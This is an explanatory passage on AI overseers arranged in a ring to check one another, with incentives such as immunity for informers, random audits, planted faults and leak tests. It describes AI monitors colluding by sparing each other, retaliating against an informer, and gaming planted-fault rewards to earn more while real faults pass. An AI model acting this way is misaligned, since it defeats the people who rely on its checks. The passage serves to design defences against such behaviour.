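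| Random audits | People re-examine a random sample of checks | People can review only a small part |
| Rotation of regulators' staff | The company changes who reviews whom | Overseers may adapt to any predictable schedule |

Immunity can be worth a great deal. In 2016, the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion for a long-running cartel, but spared MAN a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel. If overseer A has drifted into leniency through training, however, it may have no agreement to report, as Idowu and colleagues point out. Developers are easier to hold responsible than models, so a company could write the penalties into its contracts with developers and apply them to every version they supply.

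In a ring of three, C is the natural informer when A spares B, because C reviews A's work and dies out if nobody acts. But C has to look at B's original verdicts as well as A's reports on them, or it will see only that A found nothing wrong.

The company also has to respond in the right way, by repairing A's check on B or putting another overseer in charge of that check. Punishing A by giving its seats to C more quickly makes matters worse. If C replaces A at twice the usual rate, C still dies out, and B ends with 96 per cent instead of 87, because A disappears faster and nothing holds B back.

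Retaliation is harder when B can't tell who reported it. If the company inspects B only after A raises a flag, B knows that A prompted every inspection. Suppose instead that A flags 1 per cent of B's cases and the company inspects another 9 per cent at random. Then nine in ten inspections have nothing to do with A, so an inspection gives B little evidence that A reported it.

### Who guards the guardians?

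Planted faults give A a reason to check only if A doesn't know which cases contain them. If A finds out, perhaps because B was instructed to plant the faults and passed the instructions on, A can collect every reward without checking anything. It then earns 1.20 per case instead of 0.18 and has a perfect record, while every real fault gets through. The company should therefore insert the faults itself, after B has finished its work, so that B never knows where they are.

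Someone still has to choose the faults, keep them secret and give out the rewards honestly. The economist Leonid Hurwicz raised this problem in his 2007 Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* Each guard seems to need another guard, and joining the last to the first in a ring doesn't solve this if they can all agree not to check one another. Rahman's contract still needs a trusted party outside the ring, but it gives that party much less to do. If A reviews 10,000 verdicts a week, the company has to prepare 200 cases with known answers instead of repeating all 10,000 checks.

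The company can test whether the secret has leaked by comparing A's success on planted faults with its success on real ones. Suppose A finds 98 per cent of the planted faults, but people then re-examine 500 verdicts that A has reviewed and find ten real faults, of which A flagged only four. A gap this large is very unlikely to be chance. Either A can tell which faults are planted, or the planted faults are easier to find than the real ones. In both cases, the company needs someone else to prepare harder ones before it relies on A's record again.
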